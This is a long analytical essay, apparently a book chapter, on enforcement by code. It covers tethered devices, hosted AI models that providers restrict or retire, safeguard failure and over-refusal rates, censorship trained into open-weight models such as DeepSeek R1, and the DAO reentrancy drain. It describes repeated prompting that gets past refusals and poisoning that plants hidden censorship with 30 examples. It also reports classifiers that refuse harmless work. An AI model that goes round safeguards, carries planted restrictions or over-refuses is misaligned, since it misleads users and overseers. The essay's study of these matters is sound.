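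Zittrain's main example was a lawsuit brought by TiVo. In 2004 the company sued EchoStar, a satellite television firm, for using TiVo's patented technology in EchoStar's recorders. TiVo won $90 million, and in August 2006 a court in Marshall, Texas, gave EchoStar 30 days to disable recording and playback in all but 192,708 of the boxes it had placed with customers. Courts had long ordered the destruction of goods that infringed patents or copyrights, but in practice officers raided warehouses and did not collect goods from people's homes. EchoStar could reach the millions of boxes already in homes with one update, because they regularly contacted the company for new software. The order was on hold when Zittrain wrote. The companies settled in 2011, and the mass shut-off never happened.

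Zittrain called this remedy specific injunction, an order to change devices that people already have. A maker can also design a product to prevent unwanted conduct, which he called preemption. Microsoft's Zune music player, for example, let owners send each other songs but limited the recipient to three plays or three days. Tethering also makes surveillance easy. TiVo could tell that viewers had replayed Janet Jackson's "wardrobe malfunction" three times as often as any other moment of the 2004 Super Bowl broadcast. The FBI once secretly ordered a carmaker to use a car's built-in communication system to listen to the people inside, and the public learned of it only because the carmaker formally objected.

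Zittrain predicted that makers would be able to cut passages out of electronic books in the same way. In July 2009 Amazon deleted whole books, including George Orwell's *1984*, from customers' Kindle readers, because the firm that had sold them through Amazon's shop did not hold the American rights. Amazon refunded the price, and its founder, Jeff Bezos, later apologised. No court had ordered the deletion. Booksellers do not search people's homes, so a customer with a pirated paperback would have kept it. Hoofnagle, Kesari and Perzanowski write that sellers have long used contracts to limit buyers' rights, but with a tethered product they can enforce the limits automatically, without legal process.

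### The case for slack

Perfect enforcement stops or catches every breach of a rule, and it is hard to object to when the rule is good. Zittrain agreed that few people would hesitate to make murder impossible, and he thought it could be ideal to completely remove leaked medical records, images of child abuse and designs for nuclear weapons. He was much more doubtful about perfect enforcement against copyright infringement, defamation and most other online wrongs.

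Technology enforces a mistake as thoroughly as a sound decision. The US government sponsored a service to help Iranians get around their government's filters. The service had a filter against pornography, which blocked every site with "ass" in its name, including usembassy.state.gov. Societies also change their minds. Officials once banned *Ulysses*, and if they had been able to erase every copy, lifting the ban later would not have helped readers.

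Even the people a law protects may not want it enforced every time. In 2008 several media companies had not decided whether clips of their programmes on YouTube harmed them or advertised them. They could wait and see, because YouTube did not have to remove a clip until someone complained. A filter that blocked every clip would have taken away the choice to leave some up. Film studios had opposed the video recorder, but video rental later became a large source of income for them.

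When enforcement depends on many people, many people can refuse to take part. A smoking ban depends to some extent on bar owners accepting it, whereas smoke detectors wired to a central office would not need their help. Zittrain worried especially about countries without independent courts, because the features that make lawful control easy in America also make censorship easy elsewhere. Skype's distributor in China had already agreed to censor words such as "Dalai Lama" in text messages.

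Zittrain raised the objection that people who dislike a law should campaign for its repeal, not hope for lax enforcement, and gave it some weight. The objection works less well against his points about mistakes and dictatorships, because a dictatorship's critics cannot vote for repeal.

Other critics doubted the forecast. David Post pointed out that adding 500 million locked TiVos to 400 million open computers would take nothing away from the computers. Richard Stallman, who founded the free software movement, agreed with Zittrain about the value of general-purpose computers, but objected in *The Problem Is Software Controlled By Its Developer* that most users ignored security problems and were not rushing to restricted machines. Zittrain replied to Post that people might keep their computers but use them mainly to reach programs running on companies' servers, and so could no longer keep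 an old version of a program they liked. Stallman seems to have been right that panic would not drive the change, but much computing has moved to companies' servers anyway, probably because it is convenient.

### A model on somebody else's computer

A hosted AI model is more tightly tethered to its provider than a TiVo is, because the customer has no device that runs it. The weights stay on the provider's servers, and every request goes there.

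The provider can therefore see how people use the model. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it required customers to let it keep their data for 30 days to study and stop attempts to get around the model's safeguards. The company acknowledged that this policy was somewhat hurting its relationship with customers.

The company running a model can also change what it does for people who already rely on it. Willison (2026) reports that Anthropic planned to make Fable 5 less effective on requests related to building advanced AI models, without telling the user. After an outcry, the company apologised and made the restriction visible, but kept it. Constantin (2026) reports that Anthropic loosened another restriction in August, cutting the number of biology requests it blocked by about 85 percent. Users did not have to install anything and could not have declined either change.

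Finally, the provider can retire the model. In August 2025 OpenAI removed GPT-4o, which an earlier update had made flattering, from ChatGPT. The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) recounts that some users had become attached to its eager-to-please manner, and that OpenAI brought it back for paying subscribers after they protested. OpenAI withdrew it again on 13 February 2026, with about two weeks' notice. OpenAI (2026) explained that only 0.1 percent of users still chose it each day, though with hundreds of millions of users, that could be several hundred thousand people. Other companies' programs could still use GPT-4o through OpenAI's servers, but ChatGPT subscribers could not keep it as they might keep a 2005 word processor.

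The protests did win GPT-4o's users about six more months, but the decision remained OpenAI's throughout.

### The order of 12 June 2026

Governments can use the tether too. On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5 and a less restricted version, Mythos 5, the US Commerce Department used export controls to bar the company from supplying either model to any foreign national. Fortune (2026) reported that the ban covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own non-citizen employees. The company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. In 1999, Lessig and Resnick had described how a sender who must exclude some people but cannot identify them ends up excluding everyone.

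EchoStar had a jury trial, a month to comply and an appeal, during which its customers kept their recorders. Anthropic, by contrast, removed access to Fable 5 on the day it received the US government's directive. According to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. and gave no specific details of the security concern.

The government had learned that researchers at Amazon had found a way past some of Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic objected that weaker models already on sale could find the same software flaws. This account comes from Anthropic, which the order hurt, but the company did name the models it had tested. It also accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe models, and asked for a fair and open process set by statute.

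The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and access returned the next day. By then, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company had trained a new safety classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases but also flags more harmless requests during routine programming. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, describes the outcome as a fragile truce. During the suspension, customers everywhere lost access to Fable 5 but could still use Anthropic's older models and its competitors' models.

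### How often safeguards fail

A company can withdraw a hosted model completely, but it cannot get the model to refuse every harmful request. Anthropic suspects that no developer can currently build a model with safeguards that nobody can bypass. Developers publish some failure rates in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, the September successor to Fable 5, reports tests using clearly harmful and clearly harmless requests in 16 areas and seven languages. The table shows how often each model gave a harmful answer or refused a harmless request. Anthropic tested each model with and without the system prompt from its chat product, and left out the classifiers that normally screen requests.

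| Model | Harmful requests mishandled, model alone | Harmful requests mishandled, with system prompt | Harmless requests refused, model alone | Harmless requests refused, with system prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 5.33% | 0.47% | 0% | 0.34% |
| Fable 5 | 3.06% | 0.46% | 0.01% | 0.59% |
| Opus 5 | 3.66% | 1.46% | 0.09% | 0.47% |
| Sonnet 5 | 3.33% | 0.80% | 0.59% | 1.54% |

Fable 5.1 mishandled about one harmful request in 213 with its system prompt and one in 19 without it. A few paragraphs of ordinary English therefore prevented about nine-tenths of the failures that remained after training. The tradeoff was that the model refused about one harmless request in 300. Without the system prompt, Fable 5.1 did slightly worse than Opus 5, Anthropic's previous release, mostly because of questions about illegal drugs. The graders were strict, though, and many of the answers they marked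 as failures discouraged drug use but included some practical detail, such as how to make an injection safer.

Safeguards fail more often when testers are trying to get past them. OpenAI reports that in its cybersecurity tests of this kind, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5 percent of forbidden requests, compared with 59 percent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. According to its overview of Astra's safety, the new model also refuses fewer harmless requests, so reducing one kind of error need not increase the other. OpenAI's and Anthropic's figures are not comparable because the requests were different. Discussing its alignment tests, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that seeing no failures does not prove a model reliable in other settings, and the same caution applies to the zero in Anthropic's table.

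Classifiers catch some of what the model misses, but they also make errors. Anthropic sets them to block many requests that it knows are probably harmless so that they catch more of the dangerous ones, and it made this "safety margin" much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that the model refused about 35 percent of the tasks in one independent test of long projects, and nearly all the biology and cybersecurity questions in another. Without the classifiers, Fable 5 refused one harmless request in 10,000 in Anthropic's own test. The tests used different questions, but the classifiers probably account for most of the gap. When a classifier blocks a request, a weaker model answers it instead.

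### Are small controls enough?

Lessig argued in *Code* that a control can work well without being perfect. He compared people to cattle, which a thin wire fence will hold as long as it is always there, although they could easily break it. Zittrain largely agreed. He thought most people would rather slow down for a speed bump than look for a way round it. He noted that Chinese officials relied on this when they made forbidden pages fail to load, since users generally went to another site.

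AI refusals fit only part of Lessig's description, because they are small controls but inconsistent ones. Still, a user who gives up after the first refusal never discovers the inconsistency. Suppose 1,000 people want something that a model refuses 95 percent of the time. If 900 of them ask once and 100 ask up to 20 times, about 45 of the first group succeed and about 64 of the second, so the persistent users account for more than half of the successes. If the model refuses 99.5 percent of the time, only about 14 people succeed, but two-thirds of them are persistent users.

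These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real proportion of persistent users. Lessig seems to be right when a safeguard only needs to stop most people. A music publisher loses little if a few determined people extract song lyrics from a chatbot, since they could find the lyrics elsewhere, so stopping the other 900 is enough. A safeguard against help with a biological weapon has to stop the few people who will keep trying, so it matters little how many casual users give up.

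The calculation also assumes that nobody monitors the attempts, but a person who tries 20 times on a hosted service leaves 20 records. OpenAI is more cautious with accounts it assesses as higher risk, and Anthropic relies on monitoring to find and shut down successful attempts. Monitoring makes up for some of what preemption misses, which is why Anthropic wanted the 30 days of data from everyone.

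### Who gets the benefit of the slack

The slack in enforcement that Zittrain defended came mostly from people's decisions, such as a media company overlooking a clip or a bar owner declining to enforce a rule. When a trained safeguard fails, nobody has decided that the user deserves an exception. The failure may help the Swiss court clerk who resubmits a refused translation request, but it may also help someone seeking help with a fraud.

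This slack also tends to last for less time. Once programmers had broken the protection on DVDs, anyone could go on using the method, whereas Anthropic took less than three weeks to close the gap that Amazon had reported, and closed it for every user at once. Companies also respond to failures by widening the safety margin and keeping more data, so people with harmless requests are worse off when others get round the rules.

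Slack in enforcement can serve liberty. An answer that helps a drug user inject more safely counts as a failure in Anthropic's test, but many doctors would be glad she got it. The value of slack depends on the rule. Rules against helping to make weapons are close to Zittrain's exceptions, while refusals about lyrics or court rulings resemble the cases in which he wanted room for second thoughts.

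Developers have begun to create some slack deliberately. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes one model in two forms. Fable is for general use, while Mythos has looser safeguards and is for organisations that apply and pass a check on their work in biomedicine or cybersecurity. This is closer to Zittrain's kind of slack, because a person can consider the circumstances. But applicants have to identify themselves and explain their purpose, which American library users did not have to do to get a filter switched off. A student with one awkward question is unlikely to apply.

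Zittrain's last resort against a wrong ban was disagreement between governments, which might let a work survive in one country after another had erased it. Competing AI companies provide similar protection, at least while they prohibit different things. But Zittrain's main protection was a computer that its owner controlled, and customers of a hosted model don't control the computer it runs on.

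## Does open source check control by code, and do open weights do the same?

Owning a computer gives people little control over it if they cannot see what its programs do or change them. In *The Limits in Open Code*, Lessig (1999) argued that open source software gives users more control, and so makes it harder for governments to regulate people through software.

### France and the Netscape browser

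Programmers write software as source code, which other programmers can read. A program called a compiler translates it into object code, the instructions a computer carries out, which are very hard for people to read. Sellers of closed software usually supply only the object code. Open source projects publish the source code too, under a licence that lets anyone change it.

Lessig thought this difference mattered politically because a government's power depends partly on who controls the code. Suppose a government orders a software company to build a surveillance routine into its product. If the software is closed, users will have trouble noticing the routine, and more trouble removing it. They can try to work out from the object code what the program does, but this is hard, and many licences forbid it. If the software is open, programmers can find the routine and replace it.

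Lessig took his example from a speaker at the conference for which he wrote the essay. Netscape had handed the source code of its browser to an open source project called Mozilla. The French government wanted to be able to decrypt traffic protected by SSL, the protocol that browsers used to encrypt transactions, and asked Netscape to change it. Netscape reportedly replied that there was very little it could do. Even if it had put a French version of SSL into the browser, users could have replaced it with an ordinary one. Lessig thought users would have found the change much harder to identify and disable if France had made its request before Netscape released the code.

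The example doesn't isolate the effect of open source, because SSL was also a public standard that Netscape did not control, as Lessig acknowledged in a footnote. It is partly hypothetical too, since no French version existed for users to reject. Most people who install a browser never look at its source code, so they would have depended on a few programmers to spot the change and offer a clean copy, though one clean copy would have been enough for everybody.

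Lessig did not claim that open code puts people beyond regulation. The digital identity systems he worried about would help governments whether or not their software was open. He wanted a mix of open and closed software, which he compared to the mix of public and private property. "The only enemy is the extremes," he wrote. Many supporters praised open source because it worked well, but Lessig cared more about its role as a check on government, which he compared to the separation of powers.

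### Reading and replacing

His argument combines the ability to read a program with the ability to replace the parts one dislikes. Source code provides both, because someone who finds a surveillance routine in it also knows which lines to delete.

Open weights, which a developer publishes for anyone to use, mostly provide the power to replace a model's rules. Anyone with enough computing power can train the model further and change how it responds. But the weights, like compiled code, do not state those rules. Dingemanse and Liesenfeld (2025), who run an index of how open AI models are, call weights "the most inscrutable component" of a model.

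A company that sells a compiled program has the source code and could publish it, but no readable version of a model's weights exists, even at the company that trained the model. Weights are easier to modify than compiled code, though, because further training can change a model's behaviour without anyone having to understand the weights first.

| What the developer publishes | Can people read the rules? | Can people change them? |
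|---|---|---|
| Compiled program | Only by laborious reverse engineering | With difficulty |
| Source code | Yes | Yes, one part at a time |
| Weights | No | Yes, by further training, which may also change other behaviour |
| Weights, training code and training data | They can read what the developer taught the model, but not exactly what it learned | Yes, and they can repeat the training if they can pay for it |

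### What counts as open source AI

The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the usual definition of open source software, requires authors to publish a program in the form a programmer would prefer to modify. For ordinary software, that form is source code. *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0* sets out the organisation's attempt to settle what it is for AI.

The Open Source AI Definition, released in 2024, requires that people be free to use, study, modify and share an AI system for any purpose. The developer has to publish the weights, the complete code used to train and run the system, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent one. The developer does not have to publish all the data, so a hospital could describe the patient records it used without releasing them.

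Some people wanted developers to publish all their training data. The Open Source Initiative replied that this would confine open source AI to a tiny niche, since privacy and copyright law often forbid developers to share data that they may lawfully train on. It also argued that training data is not a model's source code, because nobody programs a model in the usual sense.

The data requirement still matters for Lessig's argument. The Open Source Initiative asks for a complete description of the data, including how the developer selected and labelled it. A developer that had trained its model to avoid a political subject would have to describe the examples it had used. Readers could not be sure what the model had learned from them, but they would know what to test for.

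For example, the Allen Institute for AI published the safety training data for its model Tulu 3, which covers 36 kinds of request that the model should decline. Rager, Wendler and colleagues used this list in *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (2025) to test an automated search for topics that a model refuses. The search found 31 of the 36 within 1,000 prompts. With most models, nobody outside the developer has such a list, so researchers can report the forbidden topics they found but not how many they missed.

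Few of the best-known open models meet the definition. When volunteers tested existing models against it, Pythia, OLMo, Amber, CrystalCoder and Google's T5 passed. Meta's Llama 2, Microsoft's Phi-2, Mistral's Mixtral and xAI's Grok failed because of missing components, unsuitable licences or both. The Open Source Initiative says these results are not certifications, and the models tested are now old.

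Dingemanse and Liesenfeld instead score each model on 15 features, and their August 2026 ranking covers more than 100 models. YuLan-Mini, the Swiss model Apertus and OLMo 3, all from research institutions, are near the top. DeepSeek's R1 is just below the middle, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 and Meta's Llama 4 are lower, and Alibaba's Qwen is near the bottom. Developers of the stronger models typically publish weights but say little about their data. Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report*, for instance, scores DeepSeek zero on disclosing how it acquires data.

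According to OpenUK's *AI Openness Report July 2026* (2026), the definition did not gain support, and people now tend to call models "open weight" instead of "open source". "Open weight" seems more accurate, because anyone can alter such a model but can't check it against a list of its rules.

### Censorship that comes with the download

The Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights of its reasoning model R1 in January 2025. China requires AI services to restrict some political content, and users soon noticed that R1 avoided certain questions about China, even when they ran it on their own computers without DeepSeek's servers.

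Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) studied R1's censorship systematically in *R1dacted*. They drew up 96 sensitive topics, using an archive of 1,965 articles that had disappeared from the Chinese Internet. They then collected questions about these topics from Twitter, Reddit and an AI model, discarded any that one of three other models flagged as unsafe, and kept the roughly 10,030 that R1 censored. To estimate how often R1 censors each topic, they generated 30 new questions on each. R1 censored every question on 66 of the 96 topics, and more than 90 percent of the questions on 86.

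Only 2.7 percent of the censored replies in the main collection were open refusals. The rest were set statements that praised China or gave its official position. Asked for the historical background to Taiwan's independence movement, for example, R1 replied that Taiwan had always been part of China. R1 skipped its usual written reasoning in both kinds of reply. A set statement hides the restriction, much as upstream filtering hides the fact that a page is missing.

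*Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) reports a less obvious kind of omission, found by comparing R1's written reasoning with its final answers on 99 frequently censored topics. For nearly all the topics, related words were more common in the reasoning than in the answer, so someone who can see the reasoning may notice what the answer leaves out.

R1's censorship varied with the language and the task. When Naseh and colleagues translated their questions, R1 censored 99.6 percent of them in Chinese but only 61 percent in Farsi. It summarised and translated articles on the same subjects with no sign of censorship. DeepSeek also used R1's output to train six smaller models, a process called distillation, and these censored at most 0.3 percent of the questions.

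The team also tested how easily training can put a restriction into a model. They added 30 censored answers about Taiwan to a set of 1,000 training examples and trained Qwen-2.5-7B, a small open model, on the combined set. The model then censored 191 of 200 new questions about Taiwan, but its scores on maths and science tests hardly changed, so nobody would have noticed the restriction from those scores. It also began to censor other Chinese political subjects that were not in the 30 examples. Unlike the French version of SSL, the restriction was not a separate part that somebody could remove.

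### What the server adds

DeepSeek's app censors more than a downloaded copy of its R1 model does. Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, explains that filters on the company's servers monitor prompts and replies, and interrupt or overwrite replies on sensitive subjects. Lin adds that when a company keeps its weights private, outsiders cannot tell whether the model or the filters are responsible. R1's weights are public, so outsiders can compare the app with a downloaded copy.

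Other Chinese companies divide censorship differently between the model and the service that hosts it. Alibaba's QwQ-32B clearly refused only 13 of the 10,030 questions when Naseh and colleagues ran it themselves, but its official website was much stricter. *InfoOps Bench* (2026) reports that Moonshot blocked 55 of 200 prompts critical of China before its model Kimi K3 could answer them.

Whether users can escape a restriction by downloading a model depends on where the restriction is applied. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) point out in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* that a filter on a company's server affects only that company's service, whereas a restriction in the weights is copied along with the model. Downloading QwQ avoids most of the censorship, but much of it remains in a downloaded copy of R1.

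Other open models besides R1 have such restrictions. Liu and colleagues gave ten models identical political requests, changing only the country in which they were set. Chinese-developed models, including open-weight ones, refused more often when the country was China. *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (Pan and Xu, 2026) also found more refusals and more inaccurate answers from Chinese models on 145 political questions. Pan and Xu caution that their comparison cannot show that regulation caused the difference, and the same is true of Liu and colleagues' comparisons between developers.

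### Versions with the censorship trained out

Perplexity, an American AI search company, identified about 300 topics that R1 censored, trained the model further using 40,000 prompts about them, and published the result as *R1 1776*. The company says it tested the new model on more than 1,000 sensitive examples. Naseh and colleagues put their 10,030 questions to it and found no censored replies. Lin reports that other groups removed much of the censorship by editing or compressing R1's weights directly.

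This is roughly what Lessig expected French users to do. A company abroad replaced the behaviour it disliked, and others could download the new version without DeepSeek's permission. China's government could regulate DeepSeek but not every copy of its model.

Replacing the behaviour had side effects, though. Naseh and colleagues took 600 of their questions and compared R1 1776's answers with answers they had managed to get from the original R1. Two AI judges chose the more accurate answer in each pair, and they picked the original's in 58 and 62.5 percent of cases. In one answer, R1 1776 described the dissident Qin Yongmin as a student leader in the 1989 Tiananmen protests, which he was not. The comparison is fairly weak evidence, because the AI judges can also make mistakes about history. An edit to source code can introduce errors too, but a programmer can at least see which lines changed.

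Rager and colleagues found a bigger problem in a smaller version of R1 1776, with 70 billion weights. They ran it with each weight stored in 16 bits, and again with the weights rounded to 8 bits to save memory. The 16-bit version answered questions about Tiananmen Square and other sensitive subjects, but the 8-bit version refused to discuss ten groups of Chinese political topics that the 16-bit version did discuss.

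Perplexity had tested the uncompressed model but was offering the compressed one to other companies through its API. It fixed the problem by 8 April 2025, after an engineer confirmed what had happened. The further training had apparently weakened the censorship without erasing it, so a small change to every weight was enough to bring it back.

The two research teams also disagree about DeepSeek's own 70-billion-weight model. Naseh and colleagues saw almost no censorship in it, while Rager and colleagues found that it refused a wide range of Chinese political topics. The teams used different questions and perhaps different formats. Test results for one copy of an open model may not hold for another.

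A programmer who deletes a surveillance routine can search the source code to confirm that it is gone, but Perplexity could check its changes only by asking the model more questions. Researchers have also begun to examine the weights. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) describes a feature in R1 that the researchers link to agreement with the Chinese government, but no such method yet gives a complete list of a model's restrictions.

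### Who can afford to use an open model

R1 has 671 billion weights. Stored in 8 bits each, they take up 671 gigabytes, about 42 times the memory of a laptop with 16 gigabytes. In 16 bits, they take up twice as much. People therefore compress models, even though compression brought the refusals back in R1 1776. An 8-billion-weight model fits on a good laptop but is much less capable.

Changing a model costs more than running it. Naseh and colleagues could train their 7-billion-weight model on four specialised chips, but they write that further training of a model as large as R1 is beyond academic budgets. According to Dingemanse and Liesenfeld, only a few large companies can build one from scratch. In Lessig's example, one volunteer with an ordinary computer could have replaced the French SSL, but it took a company to change R1.

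Most people will therefore use the largest open models on somebody else's servers. They still benefit, because several companies can host the same model and compete on how they alter or filter it. If OpenAI had published GPT-4o's weights, another company could have kept the model running for the subscribers who protested. An order like the one that made Anthropic switch off Fable 5 could not recall copies of an open model that people had already downloaded.

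The main drawback of choosing an open model is that it is likely to be older technology. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* says the best open-weight model is about six months behind the best closed one, and has been for several years. David Siegel, of the investment firm Two Sigma, wrote in Fortune (2026) that the most advanced models are completely closed and that the trend is accelerating. A six-month gap hardly matters to someone who wants a letter summarised, but it matters more to a company whose competitors use the latest model to write software or look for security flaws.

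### Lessig on open models

People who alter an open model can remove the developer's political censorship and also its safeguards against misuse. This worried Lessig enough that he declined to extend his support for open source software to powerful AI models.

In July 2024, Lawrence Lessig argued in *The Economist* that not all AI models should be freely available. The Berkman Klein Center's *Not All AI Models should be Freely Available, Argues a Legal Scholar* (2024) quotes his view that the benefits of publishing the weights of highly capable models must be weighed against the danger of misuse. He wrote that "at some point, that risk is clearly too great."

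He was blunter in an interview with Transformer, *Lawrence Lessig is very worried about freely available AI model weights*. "You basically have a bomb that you're making available for free," he said, and there was not necessarily any way to defuse it. He rejected the argument that openness would make AI safer, as many people think it has made software safer, and said nobody had tried to prevent nuclear war by giving every country a bomb. But he thought the models of the time were unlikely to pose a significant risk, and that open models were the only way for the developing world to get access to AI. He wanted better protections first, such as a way to shut down dangerous models through the chips they run on, and safeguards that users could not remove.

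Lessig's 2024 position is less of a reversal than it seems, since he had written in 1999 that some code should stay closed. Both times he was pointing out that nobody can take back control of something once everyone has a copy. In 1999 he was thinking of a government that wanted to spy on its citizens, and in 2024 of people who might use a model to do serious harm.

The two concerns still conflict. A government that can stop a company from publishing weights because they are dangerous could also stop it from publishing a model that answers questions the government dislikes. How much this matters depends on how narrowly the law defines danger and whether courts can review the government's decision.

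In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) argue that the US government should approve advanced models before developers release them. They think American courts would probably allow this, partly because people cannot read weights. In *Bernstein*, a 1990s case about publishing an encryption program, a federal appeals court treated source code as speech. Mark and Scher think the ruling did not protect object code, which instructs a machine, and probably would not protect weights either. They note that it does not bind other courts. Open weights are a poor check on hidden rules because people cannot read them, and if Mark and Scher are right, this also makes it easier for a government to restrict the publication of weights.

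Siegel takes the opposite side, arguing that people learn how technology works by studying open systems and that companies have built large businesses on open source software. Astral Codex Ten treats people misusing open models as a bigger concern than the models escaping human control. If the best closed models are safe, their developers would have about six months to prepare before a dangerous open model matched them.

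Governments and developers can also choose to publish some parts of a system and not others. *Untangling AI Openness* (Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, 2026) uses the term "open spectrum AI" because systems can be open to different degrees. Someone who accepts Lessig's worry about weights could still ask developers to publish the examples and instructions that teach a model what to refuse. Users could then read what the developer had meant the model to do, though they could not change its behaviour. The Allen Institute's published list for Tulu 3 shows that this is possible, although no law requires companies to do the same.

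## What happened when literal code was treated as binding law?

Lessig valued open software partly because people could read the rules it imposed on them. In 2016 thousands of investors put money into a fund that ran on public code, and agreed that the code would override any description of it in English. Within weeks, someone used a mistake in the code to take nearly a third of the money.

### A fund made of code

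A blockchain is a ledger that many computers keep in common, so that no single operator can alter it. Bitcoin's blockchain mostly records payments. Ethereum, which launched in 2015, also runs programs called smart contracts. These can hold Ethereum's currency, ether, and pay it out automatically. For example, a musician could ask fans to send ether to a program that pays her if the total reaches 100 ether by 1 June, and otherwise returns each fan's money. If the total falls short, the fans don't have to trust her to refund them or sue her to get their money back. But a smart contract runs as written, even if it contains a gap or an obvious mistake that a court could correct in a written contract.

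The DAO, short for "decentralised autonomous organisation", was an investment fund built from smart contracts. It had no conventional managers. Investors bought tokens with ether and voted on which projects to finance. More than 11,000 people put in over $150 million, according to Porter Wright's *Avoiding smart contract conflicts despite ambiguity*. The DAO Wiki recorded a balance of about 11.7 million ether, roughly a seventh of all ether at the time. The fund's terms stated that explanations on its website did not change the code, and that in any conflict "The DAO's code controls".

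### Paying before updating the books

An investor could leave by moving her share into a new fund, a step called splitting. In simplified form, the code looked up her balance, paid out that amount and then set her balance to zero.

The mistake was in the order of the last two steps. On Ethereum the recipient of a payment can itself be a program, and the payment can set that program running. The drainer wrote one that answered each payment by asking to withdraw again. The first withdrawal had not finished, so the fund's books still showed the full balance, and the fund paid again. Here is how that works for a fund of 100 ether and a drainer whose share is 10:

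| Stage | Ether left in the fund | Drainer's balance on the books | Total paid out to the drainer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the withdrawal | 100 | 10 | 0 |
| First payment | 90 | 10 | 10 |
| Second request, before the books change | 80 | 10 | 20 |
| Third request, before the books change | 70 | 10 | 30 |
| The drainer's program stops and the books catch up | 70 | 0 | 30 |

Setting the balance to zero before paying would have prevented this, because there would have been nothing left for the second request to withdraw. The real drainer also moved the tokens to another account just before the final step, so there were none left to cancel and the drainer could start again.

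Anyone could read the code beforehand, and some people did. Five days before the drain, Slock.it, the company that wrote the code, assured investors that a newly discovered bug of this type put none of the fund's money at risk. On 17 June 2016 the drainer took about 3.6 million ether, then worth about $55 million. Volunteers later used the same bug to move most of the remaining ether out of the drainer's reach.

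### "I only followed the code"

The next day somebody published an open letter in the drainer's name. The writer described the repeated withdrawals as a feature of the contract, thanked the DAO for the reward and threatened to sue anyone who took the ether back. The letter's digital signature was invalid, so nobody could confirm who wrote it.

The argument had some merit, because the investors had accepted the code as the whole of their agreement and the code had allowed every withdrawal. But while the clause established which text prevailed if the website and the code disagreed, it did not commit investors to accepting the results of a mistake that neither they nor the programmers had noticed. It also could not bind Ethereum users who had never bought a token.

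Lawyers have since tried to draft such clauses more carefully. Hinkes (2021) calls the practice "code deference" and discusses a "qualified" version that MetaCartel, a later investment group, adopted for compatibility with ordinary law.

### The majority steps in

The drained ether had gone into a new fund that ran on the same code, which prevented anyone from withdrawing it for several weeks. Ethereum's developers used the time to write a new version of Ethereum's own software. The new version moved the DAO's ether, including the drained part, into a contract that could only refund investors.

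Holders of ether could vote on the plan through a website that counted each ether as one vote. About 87 percent of the votes were in favour, but the holders of only about 5.5 percent of all ether voted, and some of them would get their own money back if the plan went ahead. The vote was not binding, and the outcome depended on which version of the software the people who ran Ethereum's computers installed. Most of them installed the new one, and the change took effect on 20 July 2016.

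A minority kept running the old software, and their ledger became Ethereum Classic. The two ledgers had the same history up to that day, so someone who had owned 10 ether now had 10 on each. The drainer kept the 3.6 million ether on Ethereum Classic, whose supporters adopted "code is law" as a principle. People who oppose a new statute usually can't carry on under the old rules, but Ethereum's software was open source, so the losing side could, as Lessig had hoped open code would allow.

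The DAO's designers had given nobody the power to declare the code wrong, so its mistake took effect. Ethereum's users had to find someone to decide afterwards what the rules meant, and the only option was a majority of the people running the network. That majority probably reached the right result, since hardly anyone had meant to let an investor withdraw the same share repeatedly. But a court would have had to hear the drainer's side and give reasons that could guide later cases.

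The lack of reasons mattered after November 2017, when a user disabled code that hundreds of digital wallets depended on and permanently froze about 514,000 ether. The owners asked for a similar rescue, but in a 2018 vote 55 percent of the participating ether opposed it. The cases differed, because no thief had the frozen ether and fewer people had lost money, but nobody had to say which difference justified refusing the rescue.

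### Official law arrives

The investors had also assumed that the code was the only law that applied to them. Reyes (2019) reports in *If Rockefeller Were a Coder* that many people thought the law might treat the investors as partners in an ordinary partnership, which would have made each liable for the whole loss. The code did not mention partnerships, but the law has default rules for people who do business together without forming a company.

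In July 2017 the SEC (2017), the American securities regulator, reported that the DAO's tokens were securities, like shares, and so came under federal law "regardless of the terminology or technology used". It did not charge anyone, so the drainer's defence went untested, but others have since made similar arguments in American criminal courts, with some success.

In October 2022, Avraham Eisenberg took about $110 million from Mango Markets, a lending and trading platform run by smart contracts. He used two accounts to bet with himself on the price of MNGO, Mango's own token, so that one account would gain if the price rose. He then bought MNGO on other exchanges, and the price jumped more than tenfold in under an hour. Mango's software counted the paper profit as collateral and let him borrow other cryptocurrencies against it. When the price collapsed, the collateral was almost worthless.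 Eisenberg defended what he did as "legal open market actions". Mango's token holders voted to let him keep part of the money if he returned about $67 million, and agreed not to seek criminal charges, but prosecutors did not need their consent.

A jury convicted Avraham Eisenberg in 2024. In May 2025 Judge Arun Subramanian vacated two of the convictions and acquitted him of the third, wire fraud (Bloomberg Law, *Crypto Trader's Convictions Vacated in Mango Markets Fraud Case*, 2025). Venable's *Venue Fatal in Crypto Fraud Case* (2025) explains that prosecutors brought the case in the wrong district and failed to prove that he made a material misrepresentation (a false statement that mattered to the deal). Mango had no terms forbidding what he did, but WilmerHale's *Reversals of Fraud Charges Highlight Difficulties in Bringing Market Manipulation Cases* (2025) notes that the judge did not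 accept Mango's design as an excuse for manipulating prices on other exchanges. Prosecutors have appealed (DL News, *Prosecutors appeal acquittal of Mango Markets exploiter Avraham Eisenberg*).

### Twelve seconds and two zeros

The brothers Anton and James Peraire-Bueno went further than Eisenberg by giving the software false data. They targeted bots that profit by trading just before and just after other people's orders. Most validators, the operators who add blocks of transactions to Ethereum, use a program called MEV-Boost, which hides a block's contents from them until they have signed a summary of it.

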